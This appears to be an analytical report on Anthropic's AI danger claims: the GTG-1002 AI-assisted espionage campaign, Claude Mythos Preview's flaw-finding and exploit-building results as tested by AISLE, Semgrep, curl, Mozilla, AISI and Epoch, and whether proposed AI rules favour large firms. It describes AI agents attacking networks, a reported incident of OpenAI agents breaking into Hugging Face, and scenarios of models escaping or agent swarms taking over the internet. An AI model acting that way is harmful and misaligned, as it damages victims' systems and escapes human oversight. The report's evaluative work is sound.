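Anthropic mentioned the 2025 GTG-1002 campaign only in passing and did not supply the missing indicators, prompts or explanation of the 80–90% figure. It called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is weaker than the "high confidence" of the year before, but it used the same phrase for other groups and may not have changed its mind. It also wrote the group's label as GTG-10002 in one place, apparently by mistake. The new indicators for other cases show that Anthropic could publish such evidence, so its silence about the original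 case is harder to excuse as a general policy.

Anthropic described autonomy more carefully than it had in 2025. It gave a range rather than one percentage, from hackers who asked Claude for help with code to systems that attacked several victims for days with minimal supervision. It stressed that people still chose the targets, and that autonomy and harm are separate matters. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person had directed every step. This undercuts Anthropic's earlier emphasis on the 80–90% figure, because a high figure doesn't by itself mean a more harmful attack.

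The new cases are also relevant to Ars Technica's question about success rates. One French-speaking activist, working alone with Claude and stolen access keys, got into at least 14 of 42 organizations, most of them connected with European politics. This shows that one person with AI could break into many organizations, but the higher success rate doesn't show that AI had improved by that much, because these targets were probably easier than GTG-1002's.

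The complaint about verification continued. The National (2026) quoted an X user who wrote that Anthropic had again made claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media had repeated them without asking meaningful questions.

### What British officials saw in November 2026

Anthropic predicted in 2025 that many more attackers would adopt GTG-1002's techniques. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that doesn't sell AI models, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had targeted organizations in several sectors with frameworks that let AI agents run hacking tools, combining them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

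The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run, but they were noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

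This partly supports both sides of the 2025 argument. Anthropic was right that the techniques would spread and that AI would make attacks cheaper, and the critics who compared AI to Metasploit underestimated how much that would matter. Anthropic was not alone in expecting this, since the NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws. But Beaumont was right that the methods were ordinary and that existing defenses worked against them. By September, Anthropic was also describing the attacks as "familiar" and arguing that only their economics had changed.

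The agency's finding does not confirm the details of the GTG-1002 case, because a rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026 isn't evidence of who attacked 30 organizations in September 2025 or how much of the work Claude did. The finding also doesn't mean that AI will keep producing only faster versions of old attacks. On December 1, a week after its finding, the agency published another warning, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, about the progress of the most advanced models.

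## Claude Mythos Preview and the independent tests of its claimed danger

Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign, but they could check more of its next major claim about AI danger, which concerned Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 that it was withholding the model from the public, it also published details of some flaws the model had found and gave dozens of organizations access to it. Over the following months, security companies, the programmers of a widely used free tool, a British government institute and an AI research group tested parts of the claim.

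### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic claimed that Mythos was much better than earlier models at both finding vulnerabilities and building exploits for them, which are separate skills. Someone who notices that a program fails to check the length of incoming data has found a vulnerability. To exploit it, they have to work out exactly which data would make the program do what they want, despite the defenses in operating systems and browsers.

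In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of high- and critical-severity zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic could describe only a few.

| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do with it |
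|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crash any machine that accepts ordinary internet connections |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Take complete control of a server that shares files over a network |
| FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on | 16 years | Crash the program; Anthropic thought anything worse would be difficult |

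Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's latest public model, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. It also reported that Mythos could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", whereas Carlini and colleagues had written of thousands.

The claimed improvement in building exploits was larger. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic also reported that engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

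Mythos found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans did not produce a working exploit for any of them. Its successful Linux exploits worked only for someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine.

Anthropic's count of serious flaws relied on the model's own severity ratings. Human reviewers agreed exactly with those ratings in 89% of 198 reports, and Anthropic extrapolated to more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. A larger review covered 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. The reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4%, or 1,094, as high or critical. Anthropic projected that this total would reach nearly 3,900.

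For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a hash of an unreleased document with the details and promised to release the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. This commitment resembles Grossman's warranty. A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the document in April, but not that the flaw is serious, and Anthropic chose which flaws to include.

In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build exploits and chain them into complete attacks had worried Anthropic more than its ability to find flaws. This ability to build attacks was one of the company's main reasons for restricting access. Most early criticism, however, was about finding flaws.

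### What Project Glasswing offered

Anthropic wanted defenders to fix their software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven launch partners included Apple, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Besides the $100 million in free usage, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. On October 6 it announced that Glasswing members would move into a larger program, in which qualifying security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

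This arrangement affected who could test the claim. Many of the organizations with access had received free usage, and several sell security products. Most skeptics had no access, so they asked whether models they could use would find the same flaws.

### Could other models find the same flaws?

Anthropic had used a fairly simple method. It put each program on an isolated computer, asked Mythos to rank the program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and assigned a separate copy of the model to each promising file. Each copy could run the program to test its guesses. Another copy then judged whether the reported flaws were real and important. About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

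AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, tried two of the published examples on small, cheap models. Its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reported the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave each of eight models the one function that contained the flaw, some context, and often a hint. Each model gave a single answer and could not run code.

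All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, which is easy to see when looking in the right place. The function copies incoming data into a 128-byte space, 32 bytes of which are already in use. That leaves room for 96 bytes, but the function accepts up to 400, so as many as 304 can spill into neighboring memory.

Only one model fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. To trigger it, an attacker has to send a number that is both below one value and above a higher one, which is possible only because the computer's numbers wrap around when they get too large, like a car's odometer. Fort's prompt told the models to consider wraparound, so even the successful model had help with the hardest step.

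After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort tested the models on that code too. Three models reported a flaw in the repaired version every time, and only one model was right in every run on both versions. A programmer who relied on most of these models would waste a lot of time on false alarms. Fort acknowledges that his first test gives an upper limit on what the models could do alone.

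Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) removed the hints. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five larger models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. It ran each model eight times per file, and none gave a complete and correct answer. Some answers came close. For example, Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, but only after blaming something else.

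Vidoc Security, which also sells a security product, got much better results from Opus 4.6. In its test, described in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first divided each file into chunks, and a separate copy then examined each one. The copies could check suspected flaws against the rest of the program's code.

Fort's second experiment, *System Over Model*, used a simple scanner that writes a security briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and checks its findings several times. He tested six models on the whole FreeBSD file without hints.

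| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The relevant function, with context and hints | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models fully explained it |
| Semgrep, whole file | The file, without hints | No complete answers | No complete answers |
| Semgrep, one function | The relevant function, without hints | All three flagship models named the function in every run | Three models gave one complete answer each in eight runs |
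| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model divided into chunks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found it in 3 of 3 runs | Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Fort, second test | The file, with automated briefings and checks | All six models found it at least once in three runs | No result reported |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs. Elicitation probably explains much of the difference, since Vidoc's method made the model look closely at every part of the file. Grading may explain some of it, because Semgrep required three separate components for full marks, while Vidoc judged for itself whether the model had reached the same underlying flaw. Vidoc did not report how many false alarms came from the other chunks of the file.

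None of these companies ran Mythos under the same conditions. Semgrep showed that a simple prompt was not enough for older models, but Mythos might also have failed in eight attempts. Anthropic reported a thousand runs across OpenBSD, but not how many were on the file with the famous flaw. Without that number, nobody can compare how often each model succeeds.

New flaws are better evidence than rediscoveries, because the answer isn't available in advance to either the model or the tester. Fort ran his scanner on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code, and it reported hundreds of possible flaws. His team closely reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising. Some were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed at least one by the time he published. The weekend's experiments cost less than $100 in total.

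APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a similar success in August. A researcher built a system in which one AI agent keeps a journal of what the others have tried and decides which specialist agent to use next. He used it to discover new zero-days in important software with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, a Chinese model with public weights. Older models could therefore find serious flaws when someone built a good system around them, though this is less convenient than asking Mythos to find them.

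### One flaw in curl, 271 in Firefox

The best-known test of Mythos itself was on curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars, televisions and most servers. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's founder, Stenberg (2026), writes that Anthropic's project offered him access to Mythos. The access was delayed, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the results on May 6. Mythos examined about 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

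Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools did. He cautioned that he could judge only one program. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easiest flaws were gone before Mythos searched the code. He also stressed that modern AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than traditional tools.

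Later discoveries don't support the common defense of Mythos that curl had few flaws left to find. The next release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, and SecurityWeek credits six of them to AISLE. By November 2026, Stenberg's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Mythos clearly missed many flaws, but it would be unfair to expect it to have found all 81, because it made a single scan, while many people using many tools found them over months.

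In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes how AISLE then submitted 29 reports. Within days, curl's team accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities. This is AISLE's strongest evidence, because the other tools' results were public beforehand and curl's own programmers judged the findings. But it compares complete systems, so AISLE could have found more through better engineering even if Mythos were the better model.

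Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published in November, reports on a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Anthropic does not appear to say which model the service uses. The service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, and the curl team accepted five. Another 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, but Stenberg still thought the service applied the term far too readily. Anthropic's larger review of the flaws Mythos found had a similar result, in that most of the findings were real but many of the severity ratings were too high.

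Mythos looked much more capable on Firefox than on curl. Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, many more than in a usual month, and credited 271 of them to Mythos. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite human researchers, though Mythos found no new kinds of flaw. A browser is much larger than curl and has to run untrusted code from any website, so there are many more places to look for bugs. Mozilla had also confirmed all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox. Mythos found more than twice as many, but perhaps with a much larger budget.

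### Tests of exploits and simulated attacks

Mythos's advantage is clearer in tests of building exploits. ExploitBench gives each model a description of a real flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets toward controlling the engine. Mythos took complete control with 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, compared with one or two for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An attacker would still have to escape the sandbox, a barrier that separates the engine from the rest of the computer. Mythos cost much more to run, so GPT-5.5 might do better with an equal budget.

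The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos on both separate skills and complete attacks. It first received an early version, which solved 73% of expert-level puzzles that require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could solve any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

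AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Early Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Early Mythos never completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to those systems.

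Anthropic gave the Glasswing participants a stronger version in April. In AISI's tests, that version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten.

AISI's test networks had no defenders watching for intruders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

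### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index and fitted a straight line to models' progress since early 2025. The April version of Mythos scored about as high as the line predicted for a model released seven months later, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line, with an interval of one to five months.

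By this estimate, a typical leading model would have caught up with Mythos around November 2026. Much of Mythos's lead came from ExploitBench, the similar ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks, and a test that Anthropic itself created. Most of the tests in the index measure exploit-building, so the index provides little evidence about how well models find flaws.

Epoch also explains why some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos. Several early comparisons used the weaker version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so their scores could not differ much.

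To assess flaw-finding, Epoch looked at public records of vulnerabilities from 21 notable organizations. The number of high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Better models could produce such a surge, but so could more spending on searches. An organization that spends 3.62 times as much on searching with the same model, and finds flaws in proportion, would also see its count rise by 262%. Anthropic had just given defenders free usage of Mythos, and OpenAI had its own defensive program.

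The surge may also have begun before the announcement. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) dates the surge in good AI-assisted reports about curl to around March. By late May his team was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. In October 2025, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reported that the AI company XBOW had submitted more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months.

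Epoch concluded that Mythos was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear. Epoch thought the practical benefit might be fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. The curl scans are poor evidence for either benefit, since most of the vulnerabilities Mythos reported were not real. Stenberg did find few errors among the ordinary bugs it listed. XBOW, which had early access, reported that Mythos was substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible flaws when it could read a program's code. That supports Anthropic's claim about finding flaws more directly than the surge does.

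### The critics' interests

AISLE's interest is the most obvious. If finding flaws requires a restricted Anthropic model, customers have less reason to buy AISLE's system, which works with models from several companies. Fort, who sells that system, argues that the advantage lies in the system rather than the model. In November 2026, Cohere, which develops its own language models, bought AISLE.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, dismissed the Mythos announcement as marketing in a video that relied mainly on research by AISLE, which he advises. His blog had said in 2025 that AI hacking would "change everything", so he isn't skeptical of AI hacking in general.

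Vidoc ends its article by recommending its own product. Semgrep's findings favor Anthropic on the main question. But Semgrep also reports that models do better when conventional software first picks out promising parts of the code, and it sells such software. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, said that the latest models, including OpenAI's as well as Mythos, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. It sells protection against the attacks that such models make easier.

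Stenberg's judgment deserves more weight because he doesn't sell a rival scanner and has thanked both sides for their help. The AISLE findings that his team accepted also deserve more weight. Fort's first test is easier to discount, because AISLE chose the hints and graded the answers.

Fort also reports that AISLE leads Anthropic in four of the eight categories in a University of California, Berkeley tracker of AI-discovered flaws. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he says that AISLE matches Mythos at finding zero-days, but he doesn't claim that it matches Mythos at writing exploits.

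### How each claim held up

The critics' best evidence is about finding flaws, while Anthropic's is about exploiting them, so both sides can be largely right. Anthropic contributed to the confusion by announcing the discovery of thousands of flaws, although it was more worried about exploits.

| Anthropic's claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos finds serious flaws that people and older tools missed for years | Supported | Developers confirmed and fixed such flaws in OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Firefox |
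| It has found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws | Partly supported | Reviewers confirmed 1,094, and the rest of the total is a projection |
| It is far better than earlier models at finding flaws | Unresolved | XBOW's tests favor Mythos and the curl results don't, and no public test gave every model the same budget |
| It is far better than earlier models at building exploits | Supported | It did far better than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and was well above the trend on Epoch's index |
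| It can do this without expert help | Partly supported | It completed AISI's simulated attacks alone, but only Anthropic has reported on untrained users |
| Criminals or hostile states could do severe damage with it | Unresolved | AISI tested it only on networks without active defenders |

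## Danger claims as a case for rules that burden rivals

In June 2026, two months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, Dario Amodei cited the model as a reason to let the US government block the release of dangerous AI. Such a law would restrict Anthropic, but it might restrict some of its competitors more. Since at least 2023, when Sam Altman asked Congress to license powerful models, critics have suspected AI companies of wanting rules that burden their rivals more than themselves.

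### Why a company might want regulation

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed regulations for the US government, described one way this can work in his 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists". The title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day each week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the two groups never had to cooperate. Yandle thought regulations last longest when both kinds of supporter want them.

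The self-interested group often gets what it wants through the details of a rule. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal power plants in effect had to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal from the western states. Many plants could have cut pollution more cheaply by burning that coal. Environmentalists got cleaner air, and eastern mines that produced high-sulfur coal kept their customers. Reading an AI rule to see whom it binds therefore helps show who gains from it.

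An AI company that warns of danger and asks for rules may be acting out of both public concern and self-interest. Those motives are harder to separate in one company than in a preacher and a smuggler who both support a ban on alcohol, one on moral grounds and the other for profit.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's "Raising Rivals' Costs", also from 1983, explains how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a large company sells 100 units at $10 each that cost $6 each to make, for a profit of $400. A new rule adds $0.20 per unit to its costs and $2 per unit to its smaller rivals' costs. The rivals produce less, and the market price rises to $11. If the large company still sells 100 units, its profit rises to ($11 − $6.20) × 100 = $480, because the price rose by more than its costs. Unlike a company that sells at a loss to bankrupt its competitors, it profits immediately,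 even if its rivals stay in the market.

The mechanism fails if the rule doesn't raise the price. If enough competitors are exempt or operate where the rule doesn't apply, they can keep selling at $10, and the large company just loses its $0.20 per unit.

### A $10 million compliance bill

Many of the costs of complying with a safety law are fixed. A developer needs testers, security staff, auditors and lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a million. A bill of $10 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, but only about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In practice Anthropic would pay more, because it has more models to test and more to secure, but even a bill fifty times larger would take less than 1% of its revenue.

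If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing. A company with $600 million in revenue pays 1.7% of it, more than a hundred times the share that Anthropic pays. Such an exemption moves the heaviest relative burden from start-ups to medium-sized challengers, which can afford it but may be more serious competitors.

Lawmakers can also base the threshold on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but this protects small companies less well. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit covers smaller and smaller companies unless the law also tests revenue or spending.

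By contrast, a power to block releases would burden companies with higher sales more, because a delay would cost them more. If a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue, a one-month delay would cost the company about $570 million. An exempt start-up would lose nothing and might gain some of Anthropic's customers.

### Altman's testimony and Andreessen's essay

Altman warned a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, that AI could go badly wrong. He proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He also said he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, although they would have to follow some rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying at the same hearing, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through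 existing agencies.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied Yandle's theory to AI three weeks later in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and open-source competition. He compared the likely result with banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when, in his account, the largest banks grew larger after new rules were introduced to restrain them. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he too had a financial interest in the outcome.

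OpenAI's lobbying didn't fit the simplest version of his theory, in which a company that wanted costly regulation as protection from start-ups should have welcomed strict European rules. That June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had asked European officials in 2022 to soften the draft AI Act. The company had argued that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought extra duties. A week after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the law, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

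OpenAI could reply that GPT-3 was much weaker than the models Altman wanted to license. But he offered senators no legal text, so nobody could check who would need a license or what it would cost. Supporting an unwritten law commits a company to little, and it can improve the company's reputation even if the law never passes.

### SB 1047 in California

In 2024, the companies could support or oppose a specific bill, California's SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions. Nobody had publicly reported training a model that large. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over serious harm.

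OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although all three could have paid for compliance far more easily than a start-up. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Altman had called for regulation and now opposed an actual bill. Andreessen's firm also campaigned against it, arguing that it would hurt start-ups. The training-cost threshold would have exempted nearly all start-ups from direct duties, but some feared losing access to free models if the bill made developers reluctant to release them.

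Anthropic first asked for amendments that would weaken the bill, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators adopted several of its suggestions. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. He later explained his "mixed feelings" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that developers cannot predict which safety requirements will matter. Anthropic had found that trivial requirements in its own safety policy could take up most of the compliance effort while the policy missed important risks.

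Elon Musk supported the bill, although his own AI company would probably have had to comply. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But that limit protected small companies and was the best answer to the accusation of regulatory capture.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that compared AI to a mysterious creature and argued that people were right to be afraid of it. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

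Two weeks earlier, Newsom had signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. Anthropic had endorsed the new bill. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Amodei cited the revenue threshold in his reply to Sacks and noted that many start-ups were Anthropic's customers.

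The law's text supports Amodei on this point. At the time, its full duties fell on Anthropic and a few companies of similar or greater size, and Anthropic already published most of what the law required. Any advantage the law gave Anthropic was over large competitors that disclosed less.

Anthropic's lobbying was also more consistent than it had been over SB 1047. It had publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a bill. OpenAI, by contrast, asked Newsom to count companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US agency. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. Sacks's theory would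 explain Anthropic's position but not OpenAI's, since OpenAI had similar costs and wanted lighter rules.

### Mythos and the June 2026 proposals

Amodei had previously argued for laws requiring developers to disclose their tests. In June 2026 he wrote that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules and called Mythos "perhaps the most emblematic example". He compared powerful AI models to airplanes, which cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration judges them safe.

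He proposed that qualified outsiders test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. To prevent abuse, its power would cover only these dangers, with safeguards against political favoritism.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes the company's proposals published under the same title and states who would have to follow the rules. It also recommends fines that are linked to a company's worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations.

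| Rules | Models covered | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, plus some modified models | Any size | Follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the model, hire auditors |
| SB 53 (in force since 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
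| Anthropic's proposal (June 2026) | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Test, accept independent evaluation, secure the weights, and stop a release if the government blocks it |

The new computing limit was one-tenth of California's and the same as the one above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". But the company test would still exempt the $20 million start-up. It would cover a rich new developer with little revenue if it spent more than $1 billion on research. A $10 million compliance bill would be less than 1% of that developer's research budget.

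Anthropic supported its proposals by stating that Mythos had discovered thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. It left out that this total was partly a projection, although the roughly 1,000 serious flaws reviewers have confirmed would have supported the same argument. Amodei's claim that Mythos could threaten the financial sector and critical infrastructure has less support, because outside testers haven't shown what the model can do against well-defended systems.

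By July the leaders of three rival companies had made related proposals. Amodei wanted a federal agency with power from the start to block releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body under government oversight, with voluntary reviews that might later become compulsory. Altman proposed an international forum that would certify companies and countries, and use access to markets and models to make them comply. Axios observed that the three leaders' companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

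That objection is strongest against a certification scheme without a size limit and weaker against Anthropic's proposal, which exempts most start-ups. A start-up that grew quickly would still eventually face the same process with less experience. Legislators could also keep the compulsory testing and drop the exemption.

The argument with Sacks resumed in August. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Amodei defended Anthropic on X after an investor criticized him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed leading companies and helped smaller ones. Lawfare notes that he had already repeatedly stressed the need to reduce hurdles for companies away from the frontier. Sacks replied that a regulatory agency for AI would create long queues for approval and give China an advantage.

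### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei feared a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He extrapolated from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Like other danger claims about future models, this was a forecast that nobody could yet test.

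The essay went beyond testing individual models. Amodei wanted companies to slow the rate at which they improved AI so that safety work could keep up. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, notes that he wrote in a personal capacity. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to check whether it kept its safety commitments.
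- Companies in democratic countries would adopt common safety standards.
- The democracies would seek an agreement with China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to give outsiders similar access. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman and Musk both endorsed a competitor's plan, but Musk also had a business interest in Anthropic's success because Anthropic was a major customer for his data centers.

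A similar idea already had support among AI company employees. In late July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. This makes it harder to treat the September essay as one company's sudden maneuver, although the signatories' employers could all benefit from a rule that protected established companies.

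Venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case for ending open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a more careful objection. He believed Amodei was sincere, but argued that commercial ambition came first and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. In Karpf's view, Amodei wanted the government to impose testing and auditing practices that Anthropic had already adopted.

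Salop and Scheffman's theory partly supports this objection. If Anthropic already spends $10 million on outside evaluation, a rule requiring it would add nothing to Anthropic's costs and up to $10 million to a competitor's. But a company that paid for evaluation out of sincere concern would also want its rivals to pay, because otherwise they could undercut it. The overlap between Anthropic's practices and its proposals is therefore weak evidence about its motives.

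Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators would be independent. Banks accept resident supervisors because the law requires them to, whereas Anthropic was inviting its evaluators. If the evaluators earned much less than Anthropic's engineers, many would eventually apply for jobs there. If they earned as much, the money might come from people with a stake in the company. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose fraud the firm failed to stop.

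Karpf and Sacks both accuse Anthropic of shaping regulation for its own benefit, but Sacks thinks the rules would be too heavy and would crush competitors, while Karpf thinks they would be too light and would let the industry supervise itself. Karpf prefers stronger enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and more liability for harm. He describes Amodei as someone who trusts the industry to regulate itself. That description fits the voluntary evaluators better than the June proposal, which would give the government power to stop a release. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, repeated the call for that power on the day the September essay appeared.

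A slowdown could help the leading company even if every developer followed the same rules. If Anthropic is six months ahead of a competitor and both halve their rate of progress, the competitor needs twelve months to reach Anthropic's present level, so Anthropic can sell the better product for longer. If only the most advanced company has to slow down, the competitor closes the gap. Amodei asked for a general slowdown, which suits the leader better, but he also had a safety reason, because Anthropic had warned that slowing down alone would let less careful companies catch up.

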